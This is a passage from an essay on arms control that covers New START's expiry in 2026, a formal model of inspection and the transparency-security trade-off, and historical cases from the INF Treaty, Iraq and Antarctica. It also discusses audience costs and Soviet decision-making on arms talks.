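Governments that could cheat unseen are a more revealing case, because reciprocity can't restrain them. If they comply, they must have some other reason. The United States and the Soviet Union were both in this position under the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States complied while the Soviet Union didn't.

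### Arms control as competition

Some historians doubt that the superpowers practised mutual restraint. *Negotiating Primacy*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that the United States used the START I treaty of 1991 to tip the nuclear balance in its favour.

The argument depends on "strategic stability", which for Schelling and Halperin meant a situation in which neither side could gain by striking first, because both had forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. They wanted to limit weapons that threatened those forces, including very accurate missiles and missile defences. But the two arsenals differed. In 1980, by American estimates, the Soviet Union had 75% of its long-range warheads on land-based missiles, mostly in silos whose positions the Americans knew. The United States had 24% of its warheads on land and 50% on submarines, which are hard to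 find.

Each government therefore called the other's best weapons destabilising. Washington wanted to cut the heavy Soviet land-based missiles, while Moscow wanted limits on American missile defences and on accurate new weapons of every kind. The final treaty cut the Soviet weapons that worried Washington most and put few limits on American high technology. *Negotiating Primacy* finds a similar pattern in the 1970s. SALT I capped launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States had begun deploying missiles with several warheads in 1970, four years before the Soviet Union.

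Other historians, such as Michael Krepon, count START I among the high points of cooperation. The evidence about American aims is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out reciprocity, because an unequal agreement can also be self-enforcing. Suppose the treaty gives the United States a payoff of 4 a round and the Soviet Union 2. With δ at 0.9, American restraint would survive a delay of thirteen rounds and Soviet restraint only two. But the Soviet Union was running out of money and would have done badly in a race. If its payoff from a race were −1 instead of 1, its restraint would again survive a delay of six rounds, so it could rationally keep to a treaty that favoured its rival.

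Such a treaty lasts only as long as the weaker side has reasons to accept it. START II, which the United States and Russia signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, the core of Russia's arsenal. It never took effect. On 14 June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. Russia was reciprocating the American withdrawal, but it was also freeing itself from a limit it disliked.

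### New START since February 2026

New START, which expired on 5 February 2026, is the most recent test of reciprocal restraint. Few Americans followed the treaty even when the Senate voted on it, and Vladimir Putin had little to fear from Russian voters. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in total. Both sides have probably stayed close to the warhead limit since the treaty expired, but neither publishes the figures needed to confirm this.

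The treaty had been failing for three years. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation and demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States did the same in return. This reciprocity applied only to the flow of information, and neither government announced that it would exceed the limits. The simple game also leaves out Russia's motive for the suspension, which was to punish American policy on Ukraine rather than to respond to extra American warheads.

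A State Department report on 2024 found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, but concluded that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" at times. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, that judgement came from national technical means, with no inspections to draw on.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification, if the United States did the same. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but the United States gave no formal answer before the deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Trump then called for a new treaty and said Russia was "grossly" violating the old one. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that an extension would have bound only the United States, and Schneider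 (2026) quotes him with approval in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*. Rubio's case was strong on inspections and data, which Russia had stopped providing, but weak on the number of warheads, given what his own department had found. Russian officials replied that they would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*.

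The estimates below come mainly from Kristensen and colleagues' work on Russia and two of their other publications, *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* and *Status of World Nuclear Forces*. The last row uses figures from the Federation of American Scientists, where they work.

| Deployed long-range warheads | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Last official count | 1,549 (September 2022) | 1,419 (March 2023) |
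| On missiles, early 2026 (estimate) | 1,596 | 1,370 |
| At bomber bases, early 2026 (estimate) | 200 | 300 |
| Possible additions on missiles | 600 to 700 | 800 to 900 |

The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons its base held, so the totals do not show that either country was over the limit. Counting only warheads on missiles, the United States is well below 1,550. Russia is 46 above it, although Kristensen and colleagues write that it "appears to remain below the limits". That excess, about 3%, is too small to mean much in an estimate of this kind. Better figures are unlikely because, as the Stockholm institute SIPRI points out, the treaty's expiry ended the official declarations that researchers used to rely on.

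Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported on 10 February that the US navy had already begun putting more missiles on some submarines, but this is doubtful. Each submarine has four launch tubes that the navy disabled to comply with the treaty, and the money Congress provided to reopen them was for work after 1 March. The broadcaster TRT World described reopening the tubes as only a potential step. In August senior Pentagon officials still did not say whether the deployed force would grow, according to Liang. The Russian state outlet Vesti reported that even Russia's envoy in Geneva, who had reason to accuse the Americans, said in July that Washington was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads.

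Ten months is also a short period in which to judge this restraint. Either country could load its bombers within days or weeks, but adding warheads to a whole submarine fleet takes many months, and adding them to land-based missiles takes several years. Both countries are already behind schedule in replacing old weapons and have little spare money or labour for a build-up. They may be holding back because each expects the other to respond to a build-up, or because neither is ready for one.

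China's nuclear buildup may show whether Russia's restraint depends on American restraint. China has about 620 warheads and is adding more, and some American strategists want a larger force that could deter Russia and China at once. If the United States expands its force for that reason and Russia then expands its own, Russian restraint was conditional, as Moscow has said. If Russia doesn't respond, it was probably content with what it had. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the superpowers' model of arms control can be adapted to three such rivals.

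The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A week earlier, Russia and its allies had formally expressed regret that nothing came of Putin's offer to maintain the New START limits for a year, as Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reported. That year ends in February 2027, and Putin has said he will then consider whether to keep observing the limits.

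## Monitoring, and why closed governments resist inspection

Reciprocity works only if each side can see what the other is doing. The repeated game treats the delay in detecting a breach as fixed, but a government can shorten it by admitting foreign inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why governments so rarely admit them. A leader can prove that a base holds no forbidden missiles by letting a rival inspect it, whereas he can't easily prove that he is resolute. If both sides would save money by disarming and could check on each other, fear of cheating can't by itself explain why they keep arming.

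"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that states resist inspection because access that shows whether they are complying may also show how to attack or outcompete them. The paper calls this the transparency–security trade-off. A closed deal avoids the problem because each side relies on its own spies and satellites. In an open deal, the state being observed also grants access.

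### Deals without inspectors

In the model, two states divide something they both want, such as territory or influence, worth 1 in each period. One of them can try to arm in secret, and if it succeeds, the other will have to concede more. The other state watches and can attack, impose sanctions or build arms of its own, all of which are costly, or offer a larger share in return for restraint.

An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds within the period with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. A closed deal is possible if

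δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

S is the surplus the two states save between them by avoiding an arms race or a war, and it is the most that the watching state can offer as a reward. G is what the other state gains by arming successfully, compared with being caught and punished. The left side is the expected loss from cheating. The cheating state loses S if its arms programme succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapons, or if the programme fails and the watching state notices. The right side is the expected gain from success minus the cost of trying.

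Suppose δ is 0.95, which makes all present and future periods together worth 20, and let S be 2, k be 0.2 and G be 8. If λ is 0.1, detection must reach about 0.22 for the deal to hold. If λ is 0.2, it must reach about 0.62. (S and G stay fixed here only for illustration. In the full model they depend on what each side would get without a deal, and a change in λ can alter that.)

Monitoring can therefore be quite poor and still work. With λ at 0.1 and τ at 0.22, about a third of the time a state that kept trying to arm would succeed before its rival caught it, yet it would do no better than by complying. Monitoring can be much weaker still if the temptation is smaller, and if G were 5 instead of 8, detection would have to reach only 0.05. For this reason, Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban, since a few hidden warheads would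 change the balance of power much less under a limit.

Once λ passes about 0.28 in this example, even certain detection isn't enough, because cheating is too likely to succeed before anyone can respond. Coe and Vaynman exclude this case by assuming that periods are short, so that a state can do little between one check and the next. That assumption is reasonable for battleships, which take years to build, but it could fail for a weapon that a state can finish quickly.

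### What inspectors learn

When spies and satellites can't make τ high enough, the state under suspicion can raise it by admitting inspectors. The same inequality then applies with the higher τ, though the inspectors' presence may also change S and G. An open deal must meet a second condition as well, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement:

1 + δF − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1 / (1 − δ)

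F is what the watching state could expect from a war or an arms race if it used everything its inspectors had learned. N is what the inspected state could expect once armed, and V is what it could expect unarmed and without a deal. The right side is the total benefit available for the two states to divide, which is 20 in the example. The left side adds the value of the current period to what each state could get by leaving the agreement. The watching state would leave by attacking, and the inspected state by expelling the inspectors and arming. If the left side is more than 20, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the agreement.

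Suppose the two states would go to war without a deal, and that war is worth 13 to the watching state and 5 to the other, which would get 13 if it had armed first. (These figures give S = 2 and G = 8.) If λ is 0.1, the deal survives as long as the inspectors' discoveries raise the watching state's value for war to no more than about 14.4. If λ is 0.2, the limit is about 13.6. A state that can arm quickly therefore needs closer inspection, but inspectors can expose less before the deal fails.

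The model implies that if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. How much else they learn depends partly on the weapon. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, so inspectors can monitor a ban on making nuclear material by visiting a handful of sites. Monitoring a ban on turning that material into bombs might require access to any base where the army tests explosives.

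How much a government loses from an inspection depends partly on the regime. In a country with a free press and privately owned factories, foreigners already know most of what an inspector would see. A closed government loses more from the same visit because it may be hiding corruption, a failing economy or a disloyal officer corps, and its weapons plants often stand next to other things it wants to hide. Its rivals are also more likely to insist on inspections, because a closed country is harder to watch from outside.

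A 1951 CIA estimate, described in the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article, compared what the United States and the Soviet Union would each learn from mutual inspection. It concluded that the United States would gain more from a general look at Soviet life, while the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" on atomic research.

Democracies have resisted inspection too, though less visibly. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it was confident Moscow would refuse. In 1984 the Joint Chiefs, the State Department and the intelligence agencies opposed a plan to open every government facility to inspectors under a chemical weapons treaty. In the 1990s the US government rejected stronger monitoring of the Biological Weapons Convention, mainly to protect its defensive research, although it knew by then that the Soviet Union had cheated.

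### Battleships, armies and aircraft

Between the world wars the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how easily each could be observed. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, and naval attachés, spies and journalists reported on them. The British Admiralty told the cabinet in 1932 that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns. Nobody could detect a ship that was slightly too heavy, but the Admiralty thought a large excess would soon be discovered. The naval treaties therefore relied on each side's own intelligence, and they held until the mid-1930s, when politics in Japan and Germany turned against them.

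A country with conscription could expand its army in weeks, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Other governments could have checked for either only by sending inspectors. Coe and Vaynman point out that Allied inspectors had supervised Germany after 1919, and that British and French officials thought the arrangement worked. Their view seems generous, given how much Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles in the 1920s, but France thought inspection good enough to demand it in any wider agreement.

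Britain refused inspection because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and it wanted to hide this. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in 1925 to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how little the promise was worth. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

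Both governments were democracies, and Britain was hiding weakness. An open society can conceal a lot about its ammunition, so the model's prediction about closed regimes is really about how much a government conceals on the particular subject.

Coe and Vaynman searched the conference records for evidence that the powers chose to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. They found little, because each country argued that the weapons it relied on most were defensive.

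### Satellites and SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials privately had doubts about them too, because Soviet inspectors might learn how American warheads were designed to get past defences. But without inspections the United States could not have told whether the Soviet Union was complying, and the proposal failed.

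SALT I succeeded eight years later without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to satellites, which had become good enough to count Soviet launchers. Their best evidence is that SALT I limited silos and submarines, which satellites can count reliably, while the freeze proposal was mainly about missiles, which they can't. If governments had wanted a deal for other reasons and only later worried about monitoring, the terms probably would not have matched what satellites could count so closely.

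The comparison is imperfect, though. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, and the technology improved between the two negotiations. The Soviet Union also had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States in 1964, so a freeze would have locked in its inferiority. By 1972 it had more land-based launchers. Moscow might have refused the earlier deal even if satellites could have monitored it perfectly.

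A closed deal leaves each side free to compete in whatever the other can't see, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after 1972 by adding warheads to their missiles.

### The gate of a missile factory

The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were harder to monitor than missiles in silos. The Soviet SS-20 travelled on a mobile launcher, which crews could move at night and hide, so the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", with access to almost any site connected with missiles. Soviet negotiators thought the Americans wanted to study their other weapons. The worry was fair, because one Soviet factory made both the SS-20 and the SS-25, a similar missile that the treaty would allow.

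The Americans then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. They might see stealth technology, radars and industrial processes that had nothing to do with the treaty. Critics inside the government called the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have allowed the Soviets to inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections.

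Engineers designed a monitoring system that limited what inspectors could learn. In late 1983 the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories, which develops nuclear weapons technology, for ways to monitor the gates of a missile factory, and the laboratory later built a full-scale demonstration site. The treaty let each country keep inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's factories and make short-notice visits to listed sites. At the Soviet plant, the system X-rayed missiles in their canisters as they left. It measured the second stage, which differed between the banned and permitted models, and showed nothing else about the permitted missile. The Soviets still complained later that the device was producing images a few centimetres larger than the agreed size.

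The Soviet government also became more willing to accept inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that foreign inspectors would see how disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were, or in his words "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. Shevardnadze later wrote that the resistance to inspection had been mostly "an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside missile factories, while the Americans wanted them only at the gates. The offer may partly have been a bluff.

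Coe and Vaynman date the "anytime, anywhere" demand to a first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, and the milder approach to a second, from 1985 to 1987. The change was probably messier than that, since much of their evidence for the American alarm comes from newspaper and magazine articles from 1987. Vaynman describes a meeting in a Miami hotel that September, less than three months before the signing, where verification was still first on Reagan's list. So the American reassessment came very late, and the prospect of an actual agreement seems to have prompted it.

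### Inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Economic sanctions would remain until it complied. UNSCOM, a UN commission, inspected most of the disarmament, and the International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear part. Saddam Hussein had his stocks destroyed in 1991 but hid much of the evidence that they had existed. His officials continued to obstruct inspectors for years. In 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

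Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed the most intrusive inspections because he feared for his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and in June 1996 he crushed a CIA-backed coup. Some 80 officers were executed or died under torture, according to The Independent. The inspectors wanted to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he slept. They also wanted access to his security services. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found that the services protecting Saddam had also concealed material from inspectors. Anyone who learned how they hid documents would have learned something about how they guarded him.

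Inspectors were also difficult to separate from spies, because the two jobs need similar skills. Scott Ritter, one of UNSCOM's best-known inspectors, told the Yale Oral History program (1998) that before he joined, he had been a Marine intelligence officer and had carried out INF inspections. The CIA placed its own people on UNSCOM teams and reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters.

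UNSCOM tried to make its inspections easier for Iraq to accept. After stand-offs at Special Republican Guard sites in March and June 1996, its chairman, Rolf Ekéus, agreed to respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns in return for access everywhere. The Washington Institute's *Dismantling Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* reports that the obstruction continued. In 1998 diplomats accompanied inspectors to the presidential sites, and an UNSCOM official told the Arms Control Association that he didn't expect to discover much on the first visits. Saddam could tolerate those visits partly because they were unlikely to find anything.

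The book chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which draws on recordings Saddam made of his own meetings, argues instead that he stopped cooperating because he concluded that no amount of cooperation would end the sanctions. In August 1991 he was already complaining to advisers that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in exchange. From then until 1995 Iraq mostly admitted only what it believed the inspectors already knew. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995. Officials then packed the hidden records into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. Western governments took the new documents as proof of how well Iraq could lie.

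American policy gave Saddam good reason to conclude that sanctions would continue even if Iraq complied. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In August 1998 Iraq announced that it would stop cooperating.

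The two accounts are mostly compatible. *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts that fear for the regime's safety mattered later in the decade, especially after 1998, when overthrowing Saddam became official American policy. Palaces and security offices caused the worst confrontations because Iraq feared spies, but it gave up on inspections altogether because it saw no reward for cooperating.

But the recordings do weaken one of Coe and Vaynman's claims, that the trade-off was Iraq's only reason for limiting inspections and that the two sides could otherwise have avoided the war. A deal in their model needs a monitoring state that would rather reward compliance than fight, and by the late 1990s that probably didn't describe the United States. Saddam let inspectors back in during 2002, and the invasion went ahead anyway. American suspicion did have some basis, since the Iraq Survey Group concluded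 that he had wanted to keep the ability to rebuild his weapons while ending the sanctions.

In principle, a neutral inspector could solve the problem by reporting only whether a state was complying. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, but its experience in Iraq shows that neutrality helps little if one party can recruit the inspectors. The 2015 agreement with Iran took a different approach, giving international inspectors wide access to nuclear plants but not easy access to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this gap, arguing that imperfect monitoring may be enough to support a deal and that Iran would not have agreed to anything that gave the Americans a list of targets.

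### Free inspection in Antarctica

The Soviet Union agreed to unrestricted foreign inspection of its Antarctic stations when it signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. The treaty bans military bases and weapons tests, and it requires every station to be "open at all times to inspection", as quoted in Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*. Time's *Disarming the Penguins* reports that the twelve governments agreed on the treaty in seven weeks. In the same period, Moscow refused to allow more than three inspections a year on Soviet territory to monitor nuclear tests.

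This is a better test of the theory than most, because the government and its leader were the same in both negotiations. If Soviet officials had objected to inspection on principle, or out of habit, they would have objected in Antarctica as well. The difference was how much inspectors could learn. Time's *Thaw Over the Ice* reported during the talks that the Soviet Union had four active research bases in Antarctica, three of them on land claimed by Australia. An inspector who visited one would have learned nothing about Soviet missiles or the state of the army.

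The West took the subject seriously. The historian Peter Beck found a June 1959 article titled "Red threat from Antarctica" in American government archives, and notes that the New York Times worried that the Soviets might turn the continent into a base. Governments also used their right to inspect. Scully's *Inspection of non-U.S. stations in Antarctica* describes American observers visiting foreign stations in January 1980, within weeks of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

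Still, Antarctica was also an easy case because neither superpower had much use for a base there, so each had little reason to cheat and gave up little by complying. The treaty is good evidence that the Soviet Union resisted inspection at home to protect its secrets, but it can't show that Moscow would have accepted inspectors for a weapon it cared about, even at a site with nothing else to hide.

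### Signing and complying

In Coe and Vaynman's model, no state breaks a deal, because they define a deal as an arrangement in which neither side has a reason to cheat. If monitoring is too weak, the two sides don't sign. Their cases therefore test which limits governments agreed to and how they planned to check them, and provide little information about what happened afterwards.

The Biological Weapons Convention is an obvious problem for the model. It had no inspectors and the Soviet Union broke it, so under the model there should have been no agreement. The most likely explanation is that the United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons regardless of what the Soviet Union did, so it lost little by signing without a way to check Soviet compliance. If so, the Convention falls outside the model rather than supporting it, because the model covers only bargains where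 one side gives something up in exchange for the other's restraint.

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty specified, and the Russian missile that led the United States to withdraw came later. This fits the theory about compliance, although Russia's relations with the West had also changed by then.

The model also assumes that a complying state never appears to be cheating. Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change their results much, but a high rate would make deals harder to sustain. In the model, a detected breach ends the deal, but the 150-kiloton test limit survived years of American accusations that were probably false.

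The severity of the trade-off is also hard to measure without looking at what governments decided. Coe and Vaynman judge it mainly from what officials said while arguing about inspections, and an official who opposes a treaty for other reasons can always cite the risk of spying. Soviet generals did something like this when they presented their own embarrassment as a danger to the state. The arms races in the article's cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that money safer inspections would have saved.

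Domestic politics plays only a small part in Coe and Vaynman's theory. They argue that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how likely the other side is to cheat and how much cheating would matter. If inspection were harmless, a government could satisfy its hawks by demanding as much of it as they liked. Their account fits some disputes, including the one over how many inspections a test ban needed. It doesn't fit New START, which already had inspections when senators held out for more spending on nuclear weapons. Nor does it explain the 1974 limit on nuclear tests, which was higher than monitoring required. According to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter on the American negotiator Paul Nitze, Nixon and Kissinger cared little about the details of SALT I as long as they had a deal before the 1972 election.

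Vaynman's own later account centres on domestic politics. A government that is sure its rival will cheat will not sign an agreement. If upheaval in the rival's politics makes the government less sure, a deal becomes worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring. States that used to trust each other respond to new doubts by formalising their informal arrangements, usually with nothing stricter than an exchange of reports. Her main example of a deal between distrustful rivals is the INF Treaty. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were trying to judge how badly a scandal and an election defeat had weakened Reagan, while American officials argued over whether the new leaders in Moscow really wanted to cooperate. Her account explains the treaty's timing, which the trade-off alone does not, because Soviet missile factories held much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983.

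## Who inside a closed government can hold it to a promise

A government that breaks an arms agreement may face retaliation from abroad, and its leader may lose votes, the support of his colleagues or his job. What a leader loses at home by breaking a public threat or promise is called an audience cost. Closed governments have no voters to fear, so many political scientists have concluded that their promises are weaker than those of democracies.

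The usual starting point is *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994), which is about crises rather than treaties. Two leaders confront each other in public, and at any moment either can attack, escalate or back down. A leader loses more by backing down the longer the confrontation continues. A leader with a demanding domestic audience is therefore less likely to back down, and the other side has more reason to believe his threats. Later writers argued that democracies have an advantage in making credible commitments of every kind.

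That conclusion holds only if voters notice a broken promise and care about it, and often they don't. Most Americans had heard little or nothing about New START when the Senate voted on it, so a president who dropped it would probably have lost few votes. Research on other kinds of treaties is also divided. Democracies seem to comply better than autocracies with environmental agreements, but worse with an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments abroad.

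### Colleagues who can remove a leader

Government insiders overthrow far more dictators than popular uprisings do, so the argument is also wrong to assume that an autocrat has nobody to fear. In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that these insiders can impose audience costs much as voters do, provided they can act together and foreigners can see that the leader is vulnerable.

Acting together is hard because a plotter whose colleagues stay at home is in serious trouble. Suppose an official gets 2 by keeping quiet, 4 by joining a plot that succeeds and −10 by joining one that fails. If q is the chance that enough others will join, he should take part when

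4q − 10(1 − q) ≥ 2

so q must be at least 0.86. If failure meant early retirement instead of prison, at a cost of only −1, he would join at 0.6. If he expected to lose his own job along with the leader, so that even success was worth only 1, he would never join.

These numbers are invented, but they show why Weeks asks who controls the secret police and who controls appointments. Before Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, they secured the support of the KGB, which he did not control. Nearly all of them kept their posts afterwards. Stalin's colleagues lacked that safety because he could have any of them arrested. Foreigners could see the difference too. The Times of London reported repeatedly on Khrushchev's political troubles after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

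Weeks tested the idea on 1,582 military disputes between 1946 and 1999. She looked at how often the target of a threat or attack responded with military action, reasoning that targets resist less when they take the other side seriously. She divided autocracies by who controlled appointments and the security services, and adjusted for relative power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute.

| Government that started the dispute | Estimated chance that the target resisted |
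|---|---|
| Established democracy | About 27% |
| Single-party regime | About 27% |
| Monarchy in which a ruling family shares power | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime, where one man controls police and appointments | 48% |

The democratic advantage disappears once personalist dictators are counted separately from other autocrats. The result holds when Weeks leaves out the Soviet Union. But how often targets resist threats is only an indirect measure of credibility. Personalist dictators may simply pick fights in which the target is more likely to resist, and scholars who have studied individual crises have found few in which audience costs mattered much, even for democracies.

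### From threats to treaties

Weeks studied threats, and her findings may not carry over to arms agreements. A leader who backs down from a threat of war does so in public, but one who breaks an arms limit usually does it in secret. His colleagues may also mind a violation less, because a failed bluff makes the country look weak while a hidden weapon may make it stronger. The officials most likely to know about the weapon are often those who asked for it. Khrushchev's colleagues blamed him for bad harvests, constant reorganisation and reckless gambles abroad, but there is no sign that they minded his breaking the testing moratorium.

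The closest evidence on treaties themselves comes from *Can you trust a dictator* (Chyzh 2014), which treats signing and complying as linked decisions. This partly answers the objection of Downs and colleagues that governments choose which treaties to join. Among autocracies, only those under "bossism", in which one man dominates a ruling party, complied less than democracies. They were also more likely than democracies to sign. Other autocracies differed little from democracies in either respect.

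Chyzh also found that governments of every type signed treaties more readily with a boss and then complied with them less. Part of a boss's poor record may therefore come from the kinds of treaties others sign with him. The results are consistent with Weeks's argument that an autocrat's colleagues can make his promises credible. But if one-man rule is the problem, dictators who rule through an army should also comply poorly, and they don't stand out in the results. The study also covers treaties in general, and a government may keep an ordinary treaty more faithfully than one that limits its weapons.

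Leaders rely on officials to carry out what they sign. *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, by Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev, describes a survey experiment designed at Stockholm University for 2,000 senior bureaucrats in ten countries, both democracies and autocracies. Each official sees hypothetical treaties that differ in subject, enforcement and how well other countries comply, and says how far their own country should comply. The researchers vary these features separately so that they can measure the effect of each.

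They expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more than officials in autocracies do, especially with treaties on political and social reform. They expect a smaller gap for technical agreements that respect a state's autonomy and that most other autocracies keep. Schmid's 2025 conference abstract repeats these expectations but gives no results. If the expectations are right, a narrow technical limit on weapons would be among the easier treaties for an autocracy's officials to support. Even then, an official who favours compliance in a survey may do nothing when a general breaks the rules.

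### The Big Five

The Soviet system for negotiating with the Americans shows how a few institutions could hold one another to an agreed position. According to Savelyev and Detinov, who took part in it, the Politburo set up a commission in 1969 to supervise the strategic arms talks. Insiders called it the Big Five. Ustinov, then the party secretary for the arms industry, chaired it. The other members were Defence Minister Andrei Grechko, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, KGB head Yuri Andropov and Academy of Sciences president Mstislav Keldysh. The government's chief coordinator of weapons production later replaced Keldysh.

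A working group of lower officials from the same institutions, known as the Five, drafted the instructions for Soviet negotiators and sent them up once everyone had agreed. Ministers settled whatever their subordinates couldn't, and the Politburo gave formal approval. By the time a Soviet delegate offered a number in Geneva or Helsinki, the army, the diplomats, the secret police and the arms industry had all accepted it.

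Such a position was hard to reverse because any change needed the same signatures. If each of five institutions had a 70% chance of accepting a change, and they decided independently, all five would accept it only 17% of the time. They actually influenced one another, and Brezhnev could press them to agree. But a minister who wanted to abandon a limit still had to persuade colleagues who had spent years negotiating it and had based their own plans on it.

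The same process made it hard to improve the limits. Soviet participants recalled that at Vladivostok in 1974, Brezhnev had to argue with Grechko by telephone before he could agree to leave American nuclear aircraft in Europe out of the count. When the Carter administration proposed much deeper cuts in March 1977, Moscow rejected them within days. Both episodes fit the Soviet claim that Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" over the earlier terms.

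The members did not have equal influence. For years the military had nearly all the technical knowledge about weapons, so the diplomats could seldom challenge its advice. The military still lost some important arguments. The CIA's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987) reports that growth in spending on military hardware fell to 1 or 2% a year from about 1976. When Grechko died in April 1976, Brezhnev quickly replaced him with Ustinov, a civilian whom the officers had apparently kept out of the job in 1967. In 1984 the leadership dismissed the chief of the General Staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, for pressing too hard for more money.

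The Krasnoyarsk radar shows the limits of this arrangement. Ustinov, the commission's first chairman, was also among those who chose the illegal site. None of the others stopped him, and he was still defence minister when he died in December 1984. The Big Five could prevent one ministry from abandoning an agreed limit on its own, but it offered no protection when the most powerful members thought a breach was worth it. (The biological weapons programme faced even less resistance, since few of the leaders knew about it.)

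### How Gorbachev changed the balance

Gorbachev wanted to move money from weapons to industry and needed agreements that the generals would not have proposed. He began weakening their position within months of taking office. According to the CIA assessment, he made the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, only a candidate member of the Politburo, although the two previous ministers had been full members. In July 1985 he reportedly told senior commanders in Minsk that the party ran the military. He gave civilian advisers a larger role and set up a new arms control section in the Central Committee, under a senior military expert, to get a second opinion.

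In May 1987 a young West German flew a small Cessna through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with Dmitri Yazov, a general who owed him his promotion. The institutions behind the Big Five kept working together. That autumn Zaikov, Shevardnadze and the head of the KGB all signed the paper on what to ask for in return for giving up the radar.

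Two months before the INF Treaty, the CIA thought unhappy generals were less dangerous to Gorbachev than the Politburo, where most members did not owe their positions to him. Gromyko and the party's second secretary, Yegor Ligachev, reportedly thought he was too optimistic that agreements could restrain American weapons. The agency expected his opponents to gain strength by 1990 if his policy had produced no results.

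A leader who must satisfy every ministry can promise little, but his successors will find the promise hard to undo. Weakening his opponents lets a leader promise much more, but the promise then depends more on his staying in power and not changing his mind.

The officers soon found ways to resist. In November 1990 the Soviet Union signed a treaty with 21 other countries limiting tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons in Europe. The General Staff had reassigned several army divisions to naval commands, and Moscow then argued that their equipment did not count toward the limits. Every other signatory rejected this. By then Gorbachev needed the army's support against his opponents at home, and the dispute lasted until June 1991. Two months later Yazov, whom the CIA had called "politically compliant", joined the failed coup against Gorbachev.

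Russia does not appear to have rebuilt the old system. CNA (2024), an American research organisation that works largely for the US Navy, found no comparable process devoted to arms control there today. It expects the military's specialist offices to lose experience while there are no treaties to negotiate or carry out. This matters because the officers in those offices are among those with a professional reason to want limits. CNA reports that Russian military writers, in their own journals, treat arms control as a way to plan their forces and avoid an arms race.

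### Japan's naval factions

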